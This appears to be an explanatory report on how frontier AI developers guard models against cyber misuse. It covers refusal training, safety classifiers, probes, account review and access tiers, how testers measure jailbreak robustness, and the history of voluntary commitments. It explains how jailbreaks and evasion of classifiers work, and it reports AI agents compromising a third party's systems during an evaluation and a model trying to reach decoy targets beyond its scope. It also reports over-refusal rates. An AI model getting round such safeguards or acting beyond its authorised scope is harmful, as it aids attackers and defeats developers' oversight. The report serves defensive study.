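# Safeguards against cyber misuse of frontier AI models, and why jailbreaks of them persist

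## What cyber safeguards are and how they are tested

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer these models to the public as chatbots and as agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A model that can find a flaw in a large body of code is as useful to someone who wants to break in as it is to the people who maintain the code. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures inside or around the model meant to stop people from using it for harm. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.

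The abilities that these safeguards restrict are now considerable. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access.

Governments also test the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, examines how much models could help someone carry out chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It also does red-teaming, authorised testing in which experts try to defeat the safeguards. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, does similar work. CAISI researchers tested the safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

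A model can also do damage by taking unauthorised actions of its own. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) distinguishes this from misuse by people, and refers to an incident in which AI agents compromised a third party's systems during a hacking evaluation. OpenAI afterwards built decoy targets into a similar test. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. The remedies are training a model to stay within its authorised scope and monitoring its reasoning and actions. The UK AI Security Institute assigns this problem to different teams from the one that studies misuse. Jailbreaks fall under misuse, because a person uses them to get help with an attack that the developer wants the model to refuse.

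### Dual use

Much security work is dual use, meaning useful for both defence and attack. Suppose two people ask a model to get into the same hospital's booking system and report which patient records it can reach. One works for a firm that the hospital has hired to test its defences, under a contract that names the system and the dates, while the other has no contract. The technical steps may be identical, but only the first person is authorised. The text of the request is poor evidence of authorisation, since anybody can type that they have a contract.

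A developer that blocked all cyber requests would turn away defenders as well as attackers. Anthropic instead sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as building ransomware or sabotaging a power supply through its control systems, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use covers penetration testing (breaking into a system with permission to find weaknesses) and writing exploits (code that uses a flaw to gain access). Professionals do this work every day, but Anthropic blocks it for Fable 5, along with prohibited uses, until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. Low-risk dual use is more useful for defence than attack, and benign use includes debugging and installing patches.

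One of these boundaries moves as other models improve. Anthropic counts a search for software flaws as high-risk only if it would find flaws that other widely available models could not. The same request can therefore move from a blocked category to a mostly permitted one when a competitor releases a better model. OpenAI draws its line partly by scale and autonomy. Its policy for GPT-5.6 lets a person use the model to look for flaws in code, but prohibits long, agent-run searches and chains of exploits against other people's live systems.

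### The four layers

Developers combine several safeguards because they expect each one to fail sometimes. The safeguards appear below in roughly the order they apply to a request.

Developers can limit access by deciding which version of a model each account may use. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels: the default, a level for verified defenders, and a more permissive model for specialised work such as authorised penetration testing. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a demonstration exploit for an already published flaw. At the default level, the system flags or declines the request. For a verified defender, the model writes the code but refuses to run it against a live target. Only the most permissive version will run it. Credential theft and malware deployment remain off limits even for vetted users. Anthropic's *Claude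 Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) similarly presents two versions of one underlying model, Fable with strong safeguards for everybody and Mythos for organisations that apply through a verification programme.

This is the only layer that directly concerns who is asking, but it provides little information about what that person does next. A thief who takes over a vetted account also gets its permissions, which is presumably why OpenAI requires phishing-resistant logins from users of its most permissive models.

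**Refusal training** teaches the model to decline harmful requests. The model has access to the whole conversation, including its own work so far, so it can in principle recognise when a series of reasonable questions is leading to something harmful. But it has only the user's word for who they are and what the work is for. Most jailbreaks, in the popular sense of the word, try to persuade the model not to refuse.

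A **safety classifier** is a separate, smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes two stages. A fast classifier flags anything on a sensitive topic, then a slower model trained to reason about safety classifies the answer by type of threat and blocks it if the risk is high. The two larger GPT-5.6 models also have classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes an answer. If that activity looks dangerous, the system pauses the answer and runs another check to decide whether to continue.

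On a test set that OpenAI made deliberately difficult, the combined system caught 80.6% of high-risk cyber material, compared with 94.8% for biology. The set contains many borderline cases, so this result does not mean that a fifth of all harmful cyber requests get through in ordinary use. The lower rate for cyber is consistent with the dual-use problem, since a classifier can't verify a contract any better than the model can. Classifiers also block some harmless requests (false positives), and Anthropic deliberately accepts more of these as what it calls a safety margin.

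**Account review.** After the conversation, automated systems and sometimes people review the account's activity over time. Someone who spreads an attack over many sessions may never send a message that a classifier would stop, but repeated attempts to chain exploits show up in the account's history. OpenAI can respond with closer monitoring, stricter blocking, an invitation to apply for vetted access, suspension or a ban. If another company builds a product on the model, it can attach an identifier to each of its users so that OpenAI can act against one user without affecting the others.

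The weakness of this layer is that a ban comes after the model has already given its answers, and a person who can open another account loses only some time. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" for dual-use work because it may also flag valuable defensive work.

How much protection a second layer adds depends on whether it fails on the same requests as the first. Suppose refusal training lets through one harmful request in ten and the classifier one in five. If their mistakes were unrelated, one request in fifty would pass both. If every harmful request that got past the model also got past the classifier, one in ten would pass both, and the classifier would add nothing. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason. No developer publishes enough to let an outsider calculate the overlap for cyber requests. The *International AI Safety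 Report 2026* (2026) finds more generally that evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses is limited, and that developers vary a good deal in what they disclose.

Other publications categorise safeguards differently. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, adds two that apply before the model receives any requests: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, and pre-release tests that inform whether and how the developer releases the model. Nearly everything above assumes that the model runs on the developer's computers. But anyone can download an open-weight model, run it elsewhere without an account that the developer could check or ban, and modify it to remove its refusals.

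### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour and little more, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests in a domain. Suppose a cookery assistant is forbidden to give out dessert recipes. If a user finds an odd phrasing that gets it to explain lemon tart but fails for every other dessert, the jailbreak is narrow. It would be universal if the user could put the same words in front of any dessert request and get the recipe.

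Developers worry much more about universal jailbreaks than about other kinds, and OpenAI explains why for cyber misuse in its system card. Serious help with an attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If every exchange needs its own jailbreak, the quality of the work falls and the attacker's effort rises exponentially. To illustrate, an attacker whose jailbreaks each work 90% of the time has about a 0.5% chance of getting through fifty exchanges in a row.

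That calculation assumes that one failure ends the attempt. An attacker who can go back and retry the blocked step needs only about 56 tries to complete all fifty steps. In an internal Anthropic test of Fable 5, reported by the trade publication SC Media, an automated attacker had 400 turns and could rewind whenever the system blocked it. It succeeded in 5.4% of cases, compared with 56.6% against the earlier model Claude Opus 4.8. The tasks were mostly simple, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreak on more realistic ones. So OpenAI's argument holds best when a blocked attacker loses something, such as progress on the task or their account.

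Testers define a "universal" jailbreak differently, so a statement that nobody has found one means something slightly different depending on the tester. The nonprofit FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), AISI researcher Davies uses the term for jailbreaks that let a user carry out a harmful process requiring many interactions with the model. OpenAI's outside testers provisionally count an attack as universal if it gets forbidden output on several examples, then try it on longer hacking tasks.

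### Measures of robustness

It is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof, as Anthropic says of its own models. Testers therefore measure how hard a model is to jailbreak, in three main ways.

AISI measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a working universal jailbreak. Davies compared two models released six months apart. The team broke the older one in about ten minutes, using a public attack it already knew, and needed more than seven hours for the newer one. Davies called the metric "pretty rough". It depends on who does the testing and what they have learned from earlier models. Each measurement also covers only one domain. One model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harmful request.

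Hours from different tests are not directly comparable either. Fable 5 went through a public bug bounty, a scheme in which outsiders report weaknesses. According to SC Media, participants spent an estimated 1,000 hours and made about 100,000 attempts, finding no universal jailbreak and two that worked on a specific task. An hour of testing by a member of the public is probably worth much less than an hour by AISI's specialists.

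FAR.AI estimated how many dollars an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak using its toolkit, which automatically combines known jailbreak techniques. The estimate is based on several hundred thousand prompts. An advantage of this method is that it can run identical attacks on models from different companies. The estimate measures how hard a jailbreak is to find with those tools, not its market price, and a skilled person who learns from each failure could do better. If the toolkit finds no universal jailbreak, the result is only a lower bound on the cost.

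The third measure is the share of harmful requests that a model answers. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra did not refuse 8.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol did not refuse 41%. This share is easy to compute and good for comparing one version with the next, but it is less useful for assessing the risk from a determined attacker, who will try more than once. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, twenty independent attempts have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

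OpenAI has also used a stricter version that counts completed tasks. It took the best universal jailbreak from its automated search against GPT-5.6 Sol and ran it on CyberGym, a benchmark of security tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%, and after further fixes 0%, though the 0% result applies only to that one jailbreak.

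All these numbers also depend on what the testers could see. An ordinary user learns little more than that the system has blocked an answer. OpenAI gave AISI what it calls grey-box access to the GPT-5.6 safeguards: the exact wording of the policy, the safety monitor's written reasoning, and live feedback on how the classifiers had labelled each message. A tester with this access can find out which layer stopped an attempt and why, and adjust. In every round of testing up to the launch in July 2026, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber, often within hours. FAR.AI, whose toolkit runs very large numbers of prompts, found none for GPT-5.6 Sol later that month and estimated that finding one would probably cost more than $14,000.

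Both results can be true. AISI's specialists had information that real attackers lack, and before FAR.AI published, OpenAI had worked to fix the particular jailbreaks AISI reported. The testers also differed in skill, so access cannot explain the whole gap. A developer has good reason to give testers more access than an attacker would get, since it wants to learn about weak points first. The hours these testers need to find a jailbreak therefore probably understate what an equally skilled outsider would need. Outsiders can still succeed, because they can keep trying for as long as the model is on sale, and AISI expected further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks.

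## Refusal training and the first voluntary commitments, 2022 to 2024

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. At that stage the model will continue almost any text it receives, including a request for ransomware. From 2022, developers dealt with this mainly by training the model further to help with ordinary requests and decline harmful ones.

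### How refusal training works

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the method Anthropic used. Paid workers held open-ended conversations with a model. Some asked for help with everyday tasks, while others did red-teaming, which meant trying to get the model to help with something harmful, such as planning a bank robbery. At each turn, the worker chose between two possible answers.

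Suppose a red-teamer asks a model for ransomware and gets two answers. One contains working code, and the other is a refusal with advice on backups. The red-teamer marks the code as more harmful, so the refusal becomes the preferred answer. The request, the two answers and the label make up one training example.

People can't label every answer that a model might give, so Anthropic trained a second model, called a preference model, to predict the workers' choices. It gives each answer a score. In the usual form of the method, the gap between two scores fixes the predicted probability that a worker would prefer answer A to answer B:

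P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If the refusal scores two points higher than the code, the preference model predicts that workers would prefer the refusal about 88% of the time.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The assistant answers many requests, the preference model gives each answer a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. After enough rounds, the assistant usually refuses requests that resemble the harmful examples. Training changes how likely each answer is rather than giving the model a list of forbidden topics to look up, so rewording a request can change those probabilities again.

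Bai and colleagues also tested how far they could trust the score. They split their data in half, trained a preference model on each half, then trained an assistant against one model and scored its answers with both. The two sets of scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the preference model used in training gave higher scores than the other, which suggested that the assistant was learning that model's quirks as well as what the workers wanted.

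A harder problem was that helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A preference model trained mainly on helpfulness picked the harmless answer much less often than chance would. Training on both helpfulness and harmlessness data helped a good deal, and the resulting assistant was much harder to red-team than one trained only to help. But *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) notes that a model can be harmless simply by refusing to help, so refusal is always an easy way to score well on harmlessness.

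Developers soon refined refusal training. *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human judgements for helpfulness but used an AI model's feedback for harmlessness. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI tried to reduce unnecessary refusals by having models rewrite forbidden requests into harmless ones that looked as similar as possible, then training GPT-4 not to refuse those. GPT-4 answered forbidden requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5. OpenAI also trained it on attempts by hired labellers to get round its restrictions, which made it more robust to jailbreaks but did not fully solve the problem.

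The main change since then is that an AI can write the attacks. In *GPT-Red* (2026), an AI attacker and the model under training play against each other. A scoring guide measures how close each answer comes to the most harmful one possible. The attacker is rewarded for raising that score, and the defending model for lowering it, either by refusing or by giving a safe partial answer. The system throws out attacks that already contain the forbidden material, because answering them would give the user nothing new. In 2022 the supply of attacks depended on how many conversations people could hold. A system like this one can produce far more attacks, though it still trains the model with examples, a score and a reward.

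### Why refusal training fails

In July 2023, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced jailbreaks to two features of this kind of training.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" (2023) attributed some jailbreaks to competing objectives. A model is trained to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims usually agree. An attacker can word a request so that they conflict, and the model may then answer because its training to be helpful outweighs its training to refuse.

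The other is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers a far wider range of text than safety training does, so a model can understand and act on requests in forms that were absent from its safety training and that it never learned to refuse.

To test the idea, Wei and colleagues built new attacks on these two principles and tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, with only an ordinary user's access. Their first set had 32 harmful requests, including all 16 examples that OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-4 in its report and 16 adapted from Anthropic's red-teaming. The attacks succeeded on all 32. A second set had 317 requests that both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked plainly. Across everything they tested, the attacks succeeded more than 96% of the time.

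These results are consistent with OpenAI's 82% reduction, because OpenAI counted how often the model answered forbidden requests, while Wei and colleagues measured what happened when someone tried to get past the refusal. Their test counted any answer on the forbidden topic as a success, even an inaccurate one, and it covered harmful requests in general rather than cyberattacks in particular.

Wei and colleagues argued that making models bigger would not help by itself, because the conflict between aims comes from what the training rewards, and a larger model may gain abilities faster than safety training can cover them. They concluded that a safeguard should be as sophisticated as the model it protects, since otherwise an attacker can use abilities that the safeguard lacks. This is a reason for caution about small safety classifiers, although in 2025 these did much better than refusal training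 alone. In Anthropic's automated tests, they cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%, according to AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025).

Researchers still use this explanation, though they treat it as a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it prominent but says the exact reasons for particular failures are poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new evidence for mismatched generalization, drawn from combinations of attacks that a model could resist individually.

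### Meta's tests of cyberattack requests

In December 2023, Meta began to measure how often models helped with cyberattacks specifically, which neither OpenAI's figure nor the *Jailbroken* results had shown. Its benchmark, introduced in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023), used 1,000 requests for help with attacks, 100 in each of ten categories from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Security engineers wrote sentence fragments, a program combined them into requests, and a language model rewrote the requests to make them more varied.

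Each model answered every request three times. A simple text search identified refusals. For each remaining answer, one AI model described what it would mean for an attack, and another judged whether it would help an attacker. The benchmark measured the share of all answers that were helpful to an attacker. On average, seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families complied with 53% of requests (the paper gives 52% elsewhere).

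Bhatt and colleagues checked 465 answers by hand. Of the answers the automatic judge labeled helpful to an attacker, 94% were, and it identified 84% of all the helpful answers. If those rates hold for the whole test, the judge undercounted helpful answers, and true compliance was closer to 59%.

Models refused most often when asked to help someone hide on a hacked system or run hostile code there. They were more willing to help find or survey possible targets, work that defenders also do. Models specialised for coding complied more often than general ones. Bhatt and colleagues suggested that the coding models were better able to do the work and may also have received less safety training.

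These were single requests in English, and nobody checked whether the answers could be combined into a working attack. In some, the user claimed to be a security researcher or tester, so it isn't obvious that a good model should have refused every request.

A model that refused everything would have had a perfect score on this test. To address this, the second version, *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, April 2024), added a false refusal rate, the percentage of harmless requests that a model refuses because it mistakes them for dangerous ones. *CyberSecEval 2* measured this rate on a new set of requests about security that might look malicious but were not.

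| | CyberSecEval, December 2023 | CyberSecEval 2, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama 2, Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Llama 3, Code Llama, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro |
| Average compliance with attack requests | 52% or 53% | 28% |
| False refusals of borderline requests | Not measured | Below 15% for several models, 70% for CodeLlama-70B |

CodeLlama-70B shows why the false refusal rate was needed. It refused attack requests almost as reliably as the best models, so it would have done well on the 2023 test, but it also refused most of the harmless requests. Several other models refused most attack requests while refusing fewer than 15% of the borderline ones, and Bhatt and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between refusing attacks and answering harmless requests was small. But they tested plain requests and did not look for the best jailbreak against each model.

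Bhatt and colleagues took the fall from 52% to 28% as a sign that the industry had begun to work on the problem. That seems likely, because models rarely refuse technical questions unless someone has trained them to. But the two averages cover different models, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Meta also tested its own models alongside its competitors', and its Llama 3 family had the best refusal results.

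Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama were also open-weight, so anyone who downloaded them could modify them. Soon after Llama 2 came out in mid-2023, researchers removed its safety training for $200 while keeping its general abilities, according to AI Frontiers. A compliance rate for an open-weight model therefore describes only the version that the developer released.

A third CyberSecEval paper followed in August 2024. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen collections of malicious-code requests, calls the series the longest-running set of cybersecurity tests for language models.

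### The UK tests of May 2024

Governments were by then running their own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute examined publicly available models in April 2024 and published the results shortly before an international AI summit in Seoul, according to its *Our fourth progress report*. Its *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* covers five models from major developers, identified only by colours, and gives safeguard results for four of them.

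The testers put harmful questions to each model, some from a public benchmark and some from a private set that asked for information with little innocent use. They asked first without a jailbreak, then with one fairly basic attack per model, which they had tuned on a few questions and tried on others. An automated grader and human experts judged whether the model had complied.

Without an attack, most models refused most questions, though one complied with up to 28% of the private set. With the attack, all four models complied at least once in five tries on almost every question. The institute called all the models it tested "highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks".

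It also tested whether a jailbreak makes the answers worse, since a jailbreak that produces nonsense poses little threat. It could not grade the answers to harmful questions for accuracy, so it tested the models on harmless questions about similar subjects, with and without the jailbreak. Accuracy did not fall substantially, which suggests that the jailbroken answers to harmful questions may have been correct too.

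As in *Jailbroken*, the questions covered many kinds of harm, and the institute gave no separate safeguard figure for cyber. Another part of the exercise tested hacking ability with puzzles in which the model had to find a hidden piece of text. The best models solved more than half of the puzzles written for high-school students but made little progress on those for university students. In CyberSecEval 2, most models similarly failed to completely solve small exploit-writing tasks. So in the spring of 2024 these safeguards were easy to get past, but the models they protected were fairly weak at hacking. Models have since improved greatly, and a jailbreak that was a minor problem in 2024 would matter much more on a model of late 2026.

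### What companies promised

By the time of the UK tests, the leading American developers had made public promises about safety. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments, listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

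The companies promised internal and external red-teaming that would give significant attention to how systems could "aid vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use", while recognising that the same abilities may be useful for defence and might be appropriate to include in a system. They also agreed to work towards sharing information about attempts to get round safeguards, to offer rewards for reports of weaknesses, and to publish the results of their pre-release adversarial testing. The original promises applied only to models more powerful than any then available.

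The companies promised to advance research on "increasing the robustness of AI systems against misuse". The White House text sets no minimum time that a model should withstand expert testers and no maximum share of harmful requests that it may answer. A company that found a universal jailbreak within minutes of red-teaming a new model could publish that finding, release the model and still keep its promises on testing.

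In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, outside researchers Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The researchers counted only disclosed work, so a low score may mean only that a company published little. Because the indicators follow the wording of the commitments, those on red-teaming cover whether a company tested its models and for which risks, but not how well the models resisted. Wang and colleagues criticised the commitments' vague wording and the lack of any way to monitor compliance.

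The next set of commitments came on 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit. Sixteen companies signed, including Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. More companies had joined by February 2025.

The Seoul commitments went further in that each company was to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". In the extreme, a company was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Companies were also to consider how well their safeguards work when they assess risk, according to the full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). That could include resistance to jailbreaks,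 since a safeguard that anybody can get round does little to reduce misuse risk.

But the companies chose the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate", and the text doesn't specify how effective a safeguard has to be. It covers cyber misuse less fully than the White House text did. It repeats the promise of red-teaming, now for "severe and novel threats", but mentions cybersecurity only as protection for the companies' own unreleased models.

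Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher, welcomed the Seoul promises but said that regulation would have to accompany them. Until binding rules came, governments depended on the companies' cooperation even to test models before release. Four major developers had agreed to such testing at the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given the UK institute the promised access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

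## Classifiers and the first measured gains, 2025

Under the Seoul commitments, each company decided how strong its safeguards should be, and most models still relied on refusal training alone. In January 2025, Anthropic published a design that puts safety classifiers around the model, with measurements of their benefits and drawbacks. Anthropic built these classifiers to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and classifiers aimed at hacking came later.

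### From written rules to filters

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a method that starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the permitted side includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medicines, while the forbidden side includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted side is essential because the classifier learns from it not to block everything that mentions a chemical.

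A language model without refusal training then writes requests in every category, with both harmful and harmless answers. Software produces many more examples by translating and rephrasing these and adding known jailbreaks. Another model generates new attacks, and the team mixes in harmless requests from contractors. When a new danger appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new examples, which should be much quicker than paying people to hold thousands of conversations, as Anthropic did in 2022.

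These examples train two classifiers, both of them language models. The input classifier reads the request. The output classifier reads the answer while the model is writing it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful:

P(full answer is harmful | tokens written so far)

Once the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. If the threshold is 0.5 and the estimate rises from 0.2 after ten tokens to 0.6 after forty, the user sees only the beginning of the answer. A lower threshold would stop the answer sooner, but it would also stop more harmless answers.

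### Two versions and a public challenge

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of the system, and their best-known results come from different ones.

The first was a prototype with very strict settings. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which in this test meant a single method that got answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, by Anthropic's estimate, and none succeeded. One apparent success resulted from a programming error that let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

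Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that only a universal jailbreak counted, since a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would also show a worrying gap. Of the 113 reports participants submitted, nine got useful answers to more than six of the ten questions. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report got more than five. They also thought many high-scoring answers had earned points for length rather than dangerous content. They concentrated on universal jailbreaks because a non-expert can't check the answers and needs reliable help with nearly every step. This reasoning is less reassuring if the attacker already has some expertise and needs help with only one or two steps.

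The second version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted topics, and covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's shorter account of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that this version produced the drop in jailbreak success mentioned earlier, from 86% to 4.4% across 10,000 computer-generated attempts. Computing costs rose by 23.7%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, but the increase was not statistically significant.

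Refusals rose more than average for questions about chemistry. The refusal rate also depends on how much the rules cover. When the team applied the improved method to rules covering all four kinds of weapon, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer added by replaying a sample of the prompts that participants had sent to the prototype. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with refusal training. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and then adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore caught about three quarters of what the other layers had missed. The starting figure is low partly because many participants had changed the forbidden question so much that even an unguarded model's answer did not count as a success.

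In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week, using eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline. Anthropic paid them a total of $55,000.

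A system can block more than 95% of automated attacks and still be broken within a week. This is because the 4.4% success rate is an average over a fixed list of attacks, while the participants could learn from each failure and needed to succeed only once. Some test conditions made their task easier than a real attacker's. An automatic grader showed them whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could have updated them and investigated users who repeatedly triggered them. The time limit made the task harder, since a real attacker has longer than a week.

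### A cheaper successor

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with these protections. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the model's classifiers initially covered only biological weapons. Anthropic could exempt vetted organisations from some of the blocking, and it aimed to strengthen the classifiers against newly discovered jailbreaks within days to weeks.

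Further testing showed that, because one classifier judged requests and the other judged answers, an attacker could get an answer that looked harmless unless read together with the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the request and answer together. Participants found serious jailbreaks less than half as often, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run.

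To cut the cost, the team added a cheap first check called a probe. A language model computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for each token it handles, and the probe reuses them. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

P(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are values learned in training, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. During training, the team averaged the totals over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger the probe. The probe runs on every conversation. If its score is high enough, a larger classifier also checks the exchange, and the final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%.

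Pairing the probe with the classifier also makes the system harder to evade. On earlier jailbreak attempts, their mistakes were less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers, probably because the probe uses the model's internal activity while the classifier uses the text.

The table compares the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A jailbreak counts as serious here if it got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

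| Design | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading request and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

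The clearest gain is in computing overhead, which Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts at about 1% for the final design, compared with 23.7% a year earlier. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed only about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier.

Most of the fall in refusals probably came from something other than the new architecture. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the original design for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic.

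The evidence only weakly suggests that the final design is harder to jailbreak than the original. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four serious jailbreaks on average, and testers would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed the questions and the bounty terms between rounds.

No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours. Bounty participants had also found none for the design that ran a small classifier first, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether a bounty finds a universal jailbreak therefore depends as much on who takes part as on the safeguard.

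### Expert hours at the UK institute

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of testing and covered safeguards from several companies. The institute's testers found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they examined. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

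The institute also reported progress, based mainly on the roughly fortyfold rise in jailbreaking time described earlier, from ten minutes to more than seven hours, between two models released six months apart. Both times are for biological misuse, which the institute calls one of the most heavily defended domains, so the rise is weak evidence about safeguards against hacking. Testers could no longer use a publicly known attack on the newer model and had to develop their own. The institute credits extra layers of safeguards, including Anthropic's classifiers and new safety training at OpenAI, and more work on finding and fixing universal jailbreaks. It does not name the two models. Two measurements can't establish a trend, but a fortyfold difference is too large to attribute to bad luck in testing.

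Davies reported that the gap was also wide within a single model, at five hours for biology and ten minutes for other harms. Neither Davies's talk nor the trends report gives a separate time for cyber.

Differences between companies were also large. Davies's team needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak the newest models from some providers and about five hours for those from others. Open-weight models were also quick to jailbreak. Someone refused by one company's model could therefore try another's. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) still showed large gaps between companies and between domains in August 2026.

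These gaps seem unlikely to close by themselves as models become more capable, even though a more capable model should be better at recognising misuse. The institute ran a public competition with the security company Gray Swan in which people attacked models in many different situations. It then compared each model's resistance to attack with its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. More capable models did slightly better, but the relationship was weak, with an R² of 0.097.

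R² measures how well a straight line through the data predicts one quantity from another:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors around the line) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

A value of 1 would mean that a model's capability predicted its robustness exactly, and 0 that it didn't help predict it. The value of 0.097 means that capability accounts for about 10% of the variation in robustness between models. Using the line to guess a model's robustness would typically get only about 5% closer than guessing the average for every model.

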